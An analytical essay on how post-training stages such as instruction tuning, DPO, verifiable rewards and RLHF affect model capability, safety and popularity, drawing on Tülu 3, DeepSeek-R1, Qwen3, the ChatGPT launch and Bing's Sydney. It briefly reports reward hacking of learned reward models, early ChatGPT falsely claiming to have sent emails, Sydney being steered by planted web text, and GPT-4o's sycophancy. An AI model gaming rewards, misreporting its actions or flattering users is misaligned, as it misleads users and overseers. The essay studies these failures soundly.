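None of these experiments gives good evidence that safety data makes a model more capable. The best results suggest only that safety data need not make a model much less capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concluded that earlier remedies reduced the loss of general ability but still left a slight one. Newer methods often aim only to avoid such a loss. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models with verifiable rewards, aims to improve safety without compromising general ability.

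SafeChain reports that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found losses on all three benchmarks they tested, but they used only 1,000 harmful questions from SafeChain's 40,000 examples. Their result casts doubt on the claim but doesn't directly test the full dataset.

In Sun and colleagues' main experiments, projection always left the six-test average 0.1 to 1.9 points below its starting value. Of the other setups, only Llama trained with DPO on a mixture of safety and general data raised the average, by 0.7 points. That model's average on the safety tests fell by 6 points, so the gain probably came from the general data.

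Xie and colleagues got the most promising result when they also trained s1.1-7B on rewritten refusals by adjusting only a small set of added weights. The model's average reasoning score rose from 57.8% to 59.2%, and its rate of safe answers rose from 38% to 99%. Training few weights can't fully explain this result, because Sun and colleagues tried a similar technique on Llama and its IFEval score fell from 67 to 17.

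The 1.4-point gain is also small enough to be due to chance. Most of it came from GPQA, where the model got about ten more of the 198 questions right. A comparison model trained the same way on the original refusals gained seven questions on GPQA, even though the training didn't change its scores on three safety tests. Checks for chance are uncommon. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

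## How much does each stage of post-training add?

A few developers publish a model's scores after every stage of post-training, so we can see which stages produced the gains. The most complete scores are for Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Llama 3.1 in 2024, and for two Chinese models from 2025, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. All three started with some instruction tuning. Ai2 then used preference training, followed by training with verifiable rewards. The Chinese developers used training with verifiable rewards, another round of instruction tuning, and a final round of general training with mixed rewards.

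### Learning from comparisons and learning from checks

Ai2 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning run. It starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to find the language model that earns the most reward after the penalty for straying from its starting point. That best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Turning this formula round gives the reward that a language model's own probabilities imply:

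s(answer) = β · log(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer)) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out of any comparison between two answers. DPO replaces r with s in the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model until the formula fits the recorded choices. This training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) chose DPO over PPO because it was simpler and took fewer resources to experiment with, and they got better results from a version that adjusts for answer length. They created synthetic comparisons between answers from the instruction-tuned Tülu and answers from other models, so this stage resembles AI feedback more than the original RLHF.

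With verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer. DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes 16 answers to a question and each answer gets a reward r. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the model's 16 answers to a question are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question about how to get it right.

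DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this training, including models that score each step of a solution. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that a language model learns to exploit such reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Little of R1's maths scores can therefore be credited directly to step-level feedback.

### Gains at each stage

The table gives the change in points at each stage. The Qwen3 figures come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and are for the 32-billion-parameter model when it writes out its reasoning.

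| Stage | Model | Knowledge | Maths | Code | Instruction following | Chat preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | DeepSeek-R1 | – | +43.4 | – | – | – |
| Preference training | Tülu 3 8B | +2.8 | +10.5 | −2.3 | +8.3 | +21.1 |
| Preference training | Tülu 3 70B | +4.4 | +8.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +23.3 |
| Preference training | Tülu 3 405B | +2.2 | −3.5 | +1.5 | +2.6 | +19.4 |
| Verifiable rewards | Tülu 3 8B | −0.5 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
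| Verifiable rewards | Tülu 3 70B | −0.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Verifiable rewards | Tülu 3 405B | +0.4 | +7.4 | −1.3 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Verifiable rewards | DeepSeek-R1 | +2.1 | +15.0 | +6.0 | +0.3 | +5.7 |
| More instruction tuning | DeepSeek-R1 | −0.2 | +4.1 | +1.1 | +6.1 | +6.3 |
| More instruction tuning | Qwen3-32B | −0.4 | −1.9 | −1.2 | +5.4 | +2.6 |
| Final general training | DeepSeek-R1 | −0.2 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +5.2 | +25.5 |
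| Final general training | Qwen3-32B | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +6.6 | +4.4 |

The tests differ between models, so rows for the same model are the safest to compare. Knowledge scores come from MMLU, or a revised version of it for Qwen3, and instruction-following scores come from IFEval. Maths scores come from MATH for Tülu and AIME 2024 for the others. Code scores come from HumanEval for Tülu and LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, for the others. Chat preference scores come from AlpacaEval 2 for Tülu and R1 and Arena-Hard for Qwen3. In both chat tests, an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of another model.

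The first row is the only one that starts from a base model. R1's base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems at the start of a separate reinforcement learning run. After supervised training on a few thousand worked examples, R1 solved 59.0%. A few thousand examples can hardly teach a model most of contest maths, so much of this gain probably came from getting the model to reason at length in writing before answering. The base model also had no solved examples in its prompt, which probably lowered its score.

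Tülu 3 8B shows how the choice of tests affects the credit each stage gets. Its average on twelve tests was 60.6 after instruction tuning, 64.7 after preference training and 65.1 after verifiable rewards:

gain from preference training = 64.7 − 60.6 = 4.1

gain from verifiable rewards = 65.1 − 64.7 = 0.4

On these figures, preference training produced 91% of the improvement after instruction tuning. But 43% of preference training's gain came from AlpacaEval, which tests how much an AI judge likes a model's answers. On the other eleven tests, preference training's average gain was 2.6 points, more than a third lower than with AlpacaEval included, but still well above the 0.3 points that verifiable rewards added.

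One of the remaining eleven scores, an average of six safety tests, fell at both stages, from 93.1 to 87.2 and then to 85.5. Preference training also lowered the safety scores of the two larger Tülu models, by 5.4 points at 70 billion parameters and 2.2 at 405 billion. Although preference training grew out of safety research, it made all three models less safe by Ai2's measure, while making them more popular and, on average, more capable.

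### Does each stage have its own job?

People often say that preference training makes a model pleasant to talk to, while verifiable rewards make it better at maths and code. The figures support the first claim fairly well. In all three Tülu models, preference training improved chat preference scores far more than any other score. Chat preference also improved by far the most in R1's final round, when DeepSeek first added preference rewards.

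Preference training raised MATH scores by 10.5 points in the smallest Tülu model and 8.6 in the middle one, several times as much as verifiable rewards did afterwards. The preference data included maths problems, so the models were partly learning to prefer good solutions. Preference training also raised TruthfulQA scores by 9.3 and 12.2 points in those two models. In the largest model, however, preference training lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points and verifiable rewards raised it by 7.4. Lambert and colleagues publish only one set of scores for each size, so we can't tell whether size caused the reversal.

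The gains from verifiable rewards depend heavily on which problems the developer chooses. Ai2 trained Tülu on maths problems and on instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. It used no programming problems at this stage, and Tülu's HumanEval scores hardly changed. DeepSeek did include them, and R1's LiveCodeBench score rose by 6 points. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Ai2 trained the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, another of its model families, on GSM8K, MATH and checkable instructions to raise its scores on those tasks. The gains in maths are therefore unsurprising, and the Tülu results don't show that the method improves reasoning in general.

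The amount of training probably matters too. Verifiable rewards added at most 7.4 points to Tülu's MATH score, while DeepSeek and Alibaba got much larger gains on harder problems. The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, went from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024 in 170 training steps, using a pool of only 3,995 problems. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of the three stages improved Ai2's newer reasoning model, and that longer reinforcement learning improved it further.

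DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero without instruction tuning or preference training. It learned only from rewards for right answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school maths contest) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 65.9% |
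| IFEval | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can become very good at contest maths without any preference training, at least if it starts from a large base model. It matched or beat R1 on the maths and science tests in the table. But it was far worse than R1 at following instructions, scored 16 points lower on code, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning, so few people would have paid to use it.

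R1's final round is harder to interpret because DeepSeek combined several rewards, using the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps. Guo and colleagues describe the gains in maths and code during this round as marginal. Yet R1's rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rose by 283 points, compared with 153 during the earlier round devoted to reasoning. The final round still rewarded correct code, which may explain the rise, but the scores don't show how much of it came from the preference rewards.

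Qwen3 shows a small loss of the kind people call an alignment tax. In the two stages after reasoning training, Qwen3-32B fell from 83.8% to 81.4% on AIME 2024 and from 68.4% to 65.7% on LiveCodeBench, while gaining 12 points on IFEval and 22 on an in-house test of using software tools. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skill at hard problems, and they say they accepted the trade-off. The drop on AIME is less than one problem out of 30, although they averaged over 64 attempts at each. The final stage slightly lowered the AIME score when Qwen3 wrote out its reasoning, but raised it by 2.5 points when it didn't.

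DeepSeek tried to stop R1 from mixing languages by adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language. An ablation showed that this also made performance slightly worse, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the output easier to read.

Knowledge changed least, with no stage after instruction tuning moving it by more than 4.4 points in the main table. The Tülu models reasoned in writing before answering MMLU questions, so even their gains may come from using knowledge better. On PopQA, a test of plain factual recall, preference training did not change the smallest Tülu model's score and lowered the middle one's by 2.3 points.

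### Why chat scores flatter a model

The largest numbers in the main table are for chat preference, the least reliable measure of usefulness. AI judges and human labellers both tend to favour longer answers, whether or not the extra words help. In Google's comparison of human and AI feedback, correcting for length removed more than half of the trained models' lead on summaries.

Developers know about this bias and try to limit it. The AlpacaEval figures for Tülu and R1 are length-controlled. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected answers in its training data similar in length overall, and had its judge compare each pair four times with the answers in random order. Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the preference data for the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, to train it to be concise.

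Correcting for length doesn't solve the whole problem. Lambert and colleagues tested Nemotron, which Nvidia made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Nemotron's length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 66.1%, almost double Llama's 33.4%. But its average on the other eleven tests was 72.6, down from Llama's 77.8, and it did worse on ten of them. It lost 10 points on factual recall, 9 on school maths and 8 on following precise instructions.

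The small model Magpie is a more extreme case. It scored 49.0% on AlpacaEval, twice the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but only 5.1% on MATH, where Meta's model scored 42.5%. Some of these low scores may exaggerate the problem, because Lambert and colleagues warn that many of the lowest scores in their comparison came from models that failed to follow the required answer format or repeated themselves. Even so, a model that can't follow a format is less useful to many customers, and the chat score didn't reflect this. Since that score already adjusts for length, the judge was presumably responding to something else, such as tone or layout.

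Training can also fit a model to a particular judge's preferences. To build R1's reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its own V3 model compare answers using the prompt format from Arena-Hard. R1's Arena-Hard score then rose by 16.7 points in the final round of training. The benchmark's judge was a version of GPT-4, so DeepSeek did not train directly on its judgments. But a reward built on the same judging instructions is likely to raise the score more than the model's usefulness to people. Guo and colleagues also found that longer training on preference rewards could lead R1 to exploit the reward model, which is one reason to use them for only 400 steps.

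Scores from different reports are hardly comparable. In Ai2's Tülu 3 evaluation, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 47.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. In its Olmo 3 evaluation a year later, the smaller Qwen 2.5 32B scored 81.9% on the same length-controlled benchmark. A gap that large between two models from the same family is much more likely to come from a change in the test set-up than from the smaller model being better.

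The chat gains still have some value. R1-Zero, for example, had a poor chat score and was unpleasant to use. But a 20-point rise on AlpacaEval shouldn't count twice as much as a 10-point rise in maths, as it does in a simple average.

### New abilities or better odds?

Verifiable rewards produce large gains on maths tests, and researchers disagree about whether those gains are new abilities or only elicitation. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to settle this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right, a measure called pass@k. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

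pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

In an invented example, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. Training raises its chance on one to 90% and lowers its chance on the other to zero, so its average single-attempt score rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

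Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards on maths, code and problems with pictures. They repeatedly found that the trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, by nearly 30 percentage points in some cases, but that the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score with 256 attempts steadily fell.

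A lucky guess can produce the right number from bad reasoning, so the researchers read some of the solutions. They looked at 25 very hard GSM8K problems that the base model had solved at least once, and found a valid solution to 24 of them. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it might have written them itself, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Making the trained model's output more varied narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

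Qwen3 provides independent support. Yang and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a larger one and trained it further in two ways.

| Further training | AIME 2024, average attempt | AIME 2024, best of 64 | AIME 2025, average attempt | AIME 2025, best of 64 | Chip hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.8% | 83.3% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 83.3% | 17,920 |
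| More distillation from a larger model | 74.4% | 93.3% | 65.5% | 86.7% | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score by about 13 points on both exams but did not change the number of problems it could solve in 64 attempts. Distillation improved both measures with a tenth of the compute. Yang and colleagues conclude that distillation expands the model's reasoning potential, and Yue and colleagues drew the same conclusion from a different model. But each exam has only 30 problems, and the Qwen3 evidence for expansion is one extra problem solved per exam.

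The way GRPO works gives a reason to expect these results. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of 16 attempts, and without one it gets no useful signal from that problem. Training therefore mostly strengthens methods that already succeed fairly often. But practice on easier problems could help with harder ones, and a curriculum that introduces difficult problems gradually might overcome this limitation. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that such training can take a model beyond its base, in response to the title of the 2025 study.

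The finding by Yue and colleagues also has limits. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, and most came from the Qwen 2.5 family, whose training data Alibaba has not released. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if a model has already seen test problems, rewarding it at random can work as well as rewarding right answers. A base model that had seen some of the problems would also do unusually well with hundreds of attempts. Such contamination is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern. But Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result, and suggested that models might discover new strategies by acting over many steps in an environment, rather than answering single questions as in their experiments.

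Ettinger and colleagues make a stronger claim for preference training: that their DPO data for Olmo 3 "expands the reasoning frontier of the model" beyond what supervised training achieves, and prepares it for reinforcement learning. If so, a stage descended from RLHF would deserve credit for new abilities as well as better behavior. But distillation could also explain the result, at least where the preferred answers come from a more capable model.

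The distinction between new ability and better odds matters less for long tasks. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in a million attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. Training that only improved the odds on each step would therefore turn a task the model almost never completes into one it usually completes. Better odds also matter because users usually can't pick the one good answer out of 256 unless they have a program to check them all.

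### What the stage scores leave out

Each developer measured its stages only in the order it used them, and a stage's gain depends on what came before. Reinforcement learning added 62 points on AIME when DeepSeek applied it directly to the base model, but only 15 after instruction tuning.

The stages have also become harder to separate. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into the last part of Olmo 3's pretraining to prepare the model for post-training. A gain that used to appear after instruction tuning may now be part of the base model's score. DeepSeek trained its base model on ordinary web pages and books, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned some of the results of OpenAI's post-training before DeepSeek did any of its own.

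Post-training can also pass on abilities from other models. Ai2 used GPT-4o to write solutions to many of Tülu's maths problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write its code examples. Alibaba took most of Qwen3's first worked examples from an earlier reasoning model. It trained the smaller Qwen3 models on the outputs of the larger ones instead of putting them through the four-stage process. Part of the gain from instruction tuning may therefore come from preference training that another company did on a different model.

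Each stage mixes training for safety with training for usefulness. About 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts in Tülu's instruction data, or 12%, concerned safety or requests that the model should decline. DeepSeek trained one reward model for R1 on 66,000 helpfulness comparisons and another on 106,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe, then used both in the same final round of training. We therefore can't tell from R1's scores what it would have gained from the helpfulness rewards alone. Apart from small tests such as Ai2's trial with and without the CoCoNot data, developers have mostly measured the combined effect of safety and usefulness training.

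These figures also come from developers who chose to be open. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues checked Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and found that none of the top 50 models had released its post-training data. Without that data, outsiders can't rerun those models' training stages or remove one to see what changes. OpenAI's before-and-after exam scores for GPT-4 cover the whole post-training process, so they don't show how much each stage added.

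## How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF?

Scores from each stage of training show how RLHF changes a model, but they don't explain why millions of people start using it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with low expectations. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reported more than 30 million users after two months, while MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cited estimates of 100 million.

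RLHF was only one of the differences between ChatGPT and the GPT-3 that developers had used since 2020. ChatGPT also had a stronger base model, GPT-3.5, was trained for conversation, and was free for anyone to use on a web page. Most of the public encountered all of these changes at the same time.

The ideal comparison to ChatGPT would be a free chat page running GPT-3.5 with supervised training on good conversations but no RLHF. OpenAI didn't release one, so the evidence comes from products that differ from ChatGPT in several ways. A chat window was clearly not enough for success, since Meta had released its BlenderBot chatbot months earlier and it flopped, according to Khaleej Times.

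### Two versions of GPT-3.5

The closest thing to a test of RLHF is a comparison of two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and model-written answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7, and it trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Human judgement shaped both models, so the comparison shows what RLHF adds to a simpler use of human ratings, but not what human feedback adds as a whole.

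An older model, text-davinci-001, helps isolate the effect of the base model, because OpenAI trained it by the same method as 002 but started from GPT-3. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested all three models on 21 datasets in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*. The table gives some of the models' scores out of 100, averaged over three wordings of the prompt.

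| Test | Solved examples in prompt | 001 (GPT-3, rated answers) | 002 (GPT-3.5, rated answers) | 003 (GPT-3.5, RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in laptop reviews | None | 85.2 | 86.4 | 83.8 |
| Opinions in laptop reviews | Three | 83.3 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 1.1) | None | 73.4 | 78.6 | 66.8 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 1.1) | Three | 85.4 | 82.7 | 89.6 |
| Finding names in text (CoNLL 2003) | None | 18.9 | 54.7 | 50.5 |
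| Finding names in text (CoNLL 2003) | Three | 35.7 | 61.6 | 57.7 |
| Finding names in text (ACE 2005) | None | 12.7 | 35.5 | 36.9 |
| Finding names in text (ACE 2005) | Three | 26.6 | 35.7 | 54.1 |

When the models were given no examples, the new base model raised the score on one of the name-finding tests by 36 points and on the other by 23, while RLHF lowered the first score by 4 and raised the second by 1. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) also found that both GPT-3.5 models did much better than 001 on most language tasks. Ye and colleagues conclude that 003 is about as good as 002 on most tasks and worse on two, and that RLHF makes answers more human-like without directly improving performance.

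That conclusion is slightly too simple. When given three examples, text-davinci-003 scored 18 points higher than text-davinci-002 on ACE 2005 and 7 points higher on reading comprehension. Without examples, it scored 12 points lower on reading comprehension, but that may be mostly because of how it phrased its answers. The test expects a word or a short phrase. Ye and colleagues point out that gpt-3.5-turbo, the model they identify with ChatGPT, tended to reply in full sentences, which often contained the right answer but lost marks. A single example raised gpt-3.5-turbo's score from 55 to 80. Text-davinci-003 probably did the same, because it fell further behind text-davinci-002 when only exact matches counted.

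The researchers also tested 002 on at most 1,000 questions per dataset but 003 on all of them, and scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With one example in the prompt, 002 averaged 58.8 ± 19.6 on reading comprehension, while 003 averaged 88.2 ± 1.3. A product for the general public needs to be that dependable, but 003 was no more dependable than 002 when the prompt had no examples.

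The data company Scale had the same two models label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports that with four examples in the prompt, 002 got 91.6% right and 003 got 87.2%, a difference of eleven reviews. Without examples, 003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than 002's and about the same as 002's with four examples. So on this task, RLHF did roughly what four examples could do. Developers can easily add four examples to a prompt, but ChatGPT users hardly ever will, so the same gain matters much more in ChatGPT than in a developer's tool.

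Scale found 003 much better at writing rhyming poems, and its reviewers preferred 003's explanations of its answers about 75% of the time. But Scale had supplied the human feedback for 003, so it had an interest in the result. In its tests, 003 also wrote about 65% more than 002 when summarising the same articles, and averaged 42 words to 002's 23 when asked for a single sentence. Reviewers may therefore have preferred 003 partly because it wrote more.

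We also don't know that RLHF was the only change. OpenAI warned developers that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so even models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. OpenAI could also have improved 003 in other ways. The comparison supports the modest claim that RLHF made GPT-3.5 easier to use without examples, and raised some of its test scores while lowering others.

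### What the builders thought they had changed

*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) calls RLHF ChatGPT's "secret sauce", but it also interviews four people who worked on ChatGPT, and they mostly talk about other things. Liam Fedus said the team started from the same language model as InstructGPT, used a similar method, and added some conversational data, which had "a big positive impact". John Schulman said ChatGPT wasn't substantially better than earlier models on standard benchmarks, but was more accessible and better at inferring what a user wanted. Jan Leike noted that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year.

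OpenAI's earlier use of RLHF in InstructGPT doesn't rule out RLHF as a reason ChatGPT took off when InstructGPT hadn't, because RLHF was still new to nearly all of OpenAI's customers. The InstructGPT models developers had been using, 001 and 002, were trained on highly rated answers rather than with RLHF. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which did use RLHF, only two days before ChatGPT, so nobody had time to see how popular an RLHF version of GPT-3.5 would become without a chat page.

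Training for conversation also overlaps with RLHF. Leike told Heaven that people compared ChatGPT's responses and that the team wanted it to ask follow-up questions when a request was unclear. Sandhini Agarwal said the model learned to refuse many requests through its training on human preferences. So at least some of ChatGPT's conversational manner came from RLHF. Fedus didn't say how much of the conversational data was comparisons and how much was good dialogues for the model to imitate.

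A few demonstrations were enough to fix some faults. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 interview with Patel, Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things had fixed the problem, even though they were mixed in with all the other data. The model then also gave sensible answers about missing abilities that the examples hadn't covered.

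ChatGPT's builders can reliably report what they changed, but their explanations of why the public liked it are much less reliable. Leike said of its popularity, "honestly, we don't understand".

### Would good dialogues have done as well?

Early in 2023, Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, defended his years of work on RLHF against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He argued in part that RLHF didn't yet matter much to AI companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other simple fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems.

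ChatGPT had just launched, and Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many safety researchers publish, found this hard to believe. He thought RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano replied that Habryka had overlooked the better base model. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to its conversational format, its ease of access, and the public not having noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

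Christiano was right about the base model, as the jump from 001 to 002 shows. It is harder to say whether good dialogues would have been enough. Sharma and colleagues later found that imitation can match AI feedback, but this doesn't settle the question, because their models imitated GPT-4 and OpenAI had no stronger chatbot to copy in 2022. It would have had to pay people to write the dialogues or select the best of its own model's attempts. RLHF had beaten imitation in OpenAI's earlier study of Reddit summaries, though it took a lot of extra labour.

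Habryka's best argument was about control. He thought writing demonstrations instead of using RLHF would have taken much more work and made it harder to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he saw as the main problem with earlier chatbots. (Christiano thought their main problem was that the underlying models were far weaker.) The scores for 002 and 003 don't test Habryka's argument, since they measure average accuracy on ordinary questions. Two models with the same average could differ a lot in their worst answers, and a large company may care more about the worst answer in a million, especially when users are trying to provoke the model.

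### The Bing comparison

A few weeks after this exchange began, Habryka thought he had found the missing test in Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. Users were posting hostile and erratic replies from the chatbot, which was known internally as Sydney. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with supervised training on chat transcripts instead of RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed how a chatbot trained by the next-best method behaved, and RLHF was what made a chatbot good enough to sell.

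The argument depends on a guess about whether Bing's model used RLHF, which nobody in the exchange could confirm. OpenAI told Heaven only that Bing used a "next-generation" model that Microsoft had customised for search and that incorporated "advancements from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5". Those advancements may or may not have included RLHF.

Even if the guess was right, Sydney is a poor stand-in for a ChatGPT without RLHF. It had a different and probably stronger base model, and a different company had customised it. It also read web pages while answering, which ChatGPT did not do at launch, and some users planted text online to steer it.

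The most damaging objection is that Sydney was bad even by the standards of supervised training. A participant in the discussion pointed out that it repeated itself a lot, unlike text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which were both trained without RLHF. This suggests that Microsoft had used poor data or trained the model badly. Habryka doubted it, and offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, it would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT. That would have been a better test than Sydney as launched, which provides very little evidence about how much RLHF would have helped.

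### Guesses in dollars and weeks

Habryka and Christiano also tried to estimate how much ChatGPT had sped up AI progress. Both made clear that every figure they gave in this exchange was a guess.

Habryka started from the claim that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, mostly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first called this unreasonable. He said that if one product deserved that much credit, then the credit due to OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, better chips and everything else would add up to far more than the total variation in investment.

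He later withdrew part of this objection, because independent effects don't simply add. Their squares do. If n independent factors each push investment up or down by an amount e, the typical total variation is

total variation = e · √n

A hundred separate effects of $10 billion each add up to $1 trillion, so a $10 billion effect can be one of a hundred similar ones if the total is that large.

Habryka also turned out to be counting AI investment very broadly, at $200–500 billion for 2023. Ten billion dollars is 2–5% of that, and Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of that size. They still disagreed about how much it had shortened timelines (the time until AI systems match people across most kinds of work).

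| Guess | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Investment added by ChatGPT | About $10 billion, on Habryka's broad definition | About $10 billion |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | Small (no figure) | At least half |
| Time by which ChatGPT shortened timelines | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building very capable AI. He guessed that this made each dollar three to five times as important. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Christiano thought the public would soon have learned how good language models were anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI released it in March 2023.

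These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, so we have to multiply them by RLHF's share to get its part. With a share of half, Habryka's estimate comes to 4–8 weeks. Christiano gave no share, but assuming a tenth, his estimate comes to less than three days. The two estimates would then be much further apart for RLHF than for ChatGPT, and most of the extra gap would come from the question that the comparison of 002 and 003 was supposed to answer.

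Christiano later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He also guessed that this work put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

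Christiano's guess isn't an estimate of RLHF's effect, because it covers only one person's work and includes his part in training language models, which he considered a stronger reason than RLHF for criticising safety researchers. He also isn't a disinterested judge of his own influence. Still, the guess is useful because it shows how little acceleration he thought was involved, even though he ranked himself so high.

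### When users approve of a worse model

An update to GPT-4o, a later model behind ChatGPT, is a good reason to be careful about treating ChatGPT's popularity as a sign that it was useful, as this whole debate does. OpenAI began rolling the update out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

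OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. In the account Willison quotes, OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One of the changes was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

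Suppose, for example, that the main reward is 0.8 for a candid answer and 0.5 for a flattering one, while a second reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, is 0.4 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. Training on the main reward alone favours the candid answer. If the two rewards count equally, the candid answer averages 0.6 and the flattering one 0.7, so training makes flattery more likely even though the main reward hasn't changed.

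OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't catch GPT-4o's sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different people. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

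Schulman had described the ordinary version of this incentive to Patel a year earlier, saying that a model trained with RLHF "is just trying to produce a message that is pleasing to a human". He meant this as reassurance that such a model would have no other goal, but a pleasing message can still be bad advice.

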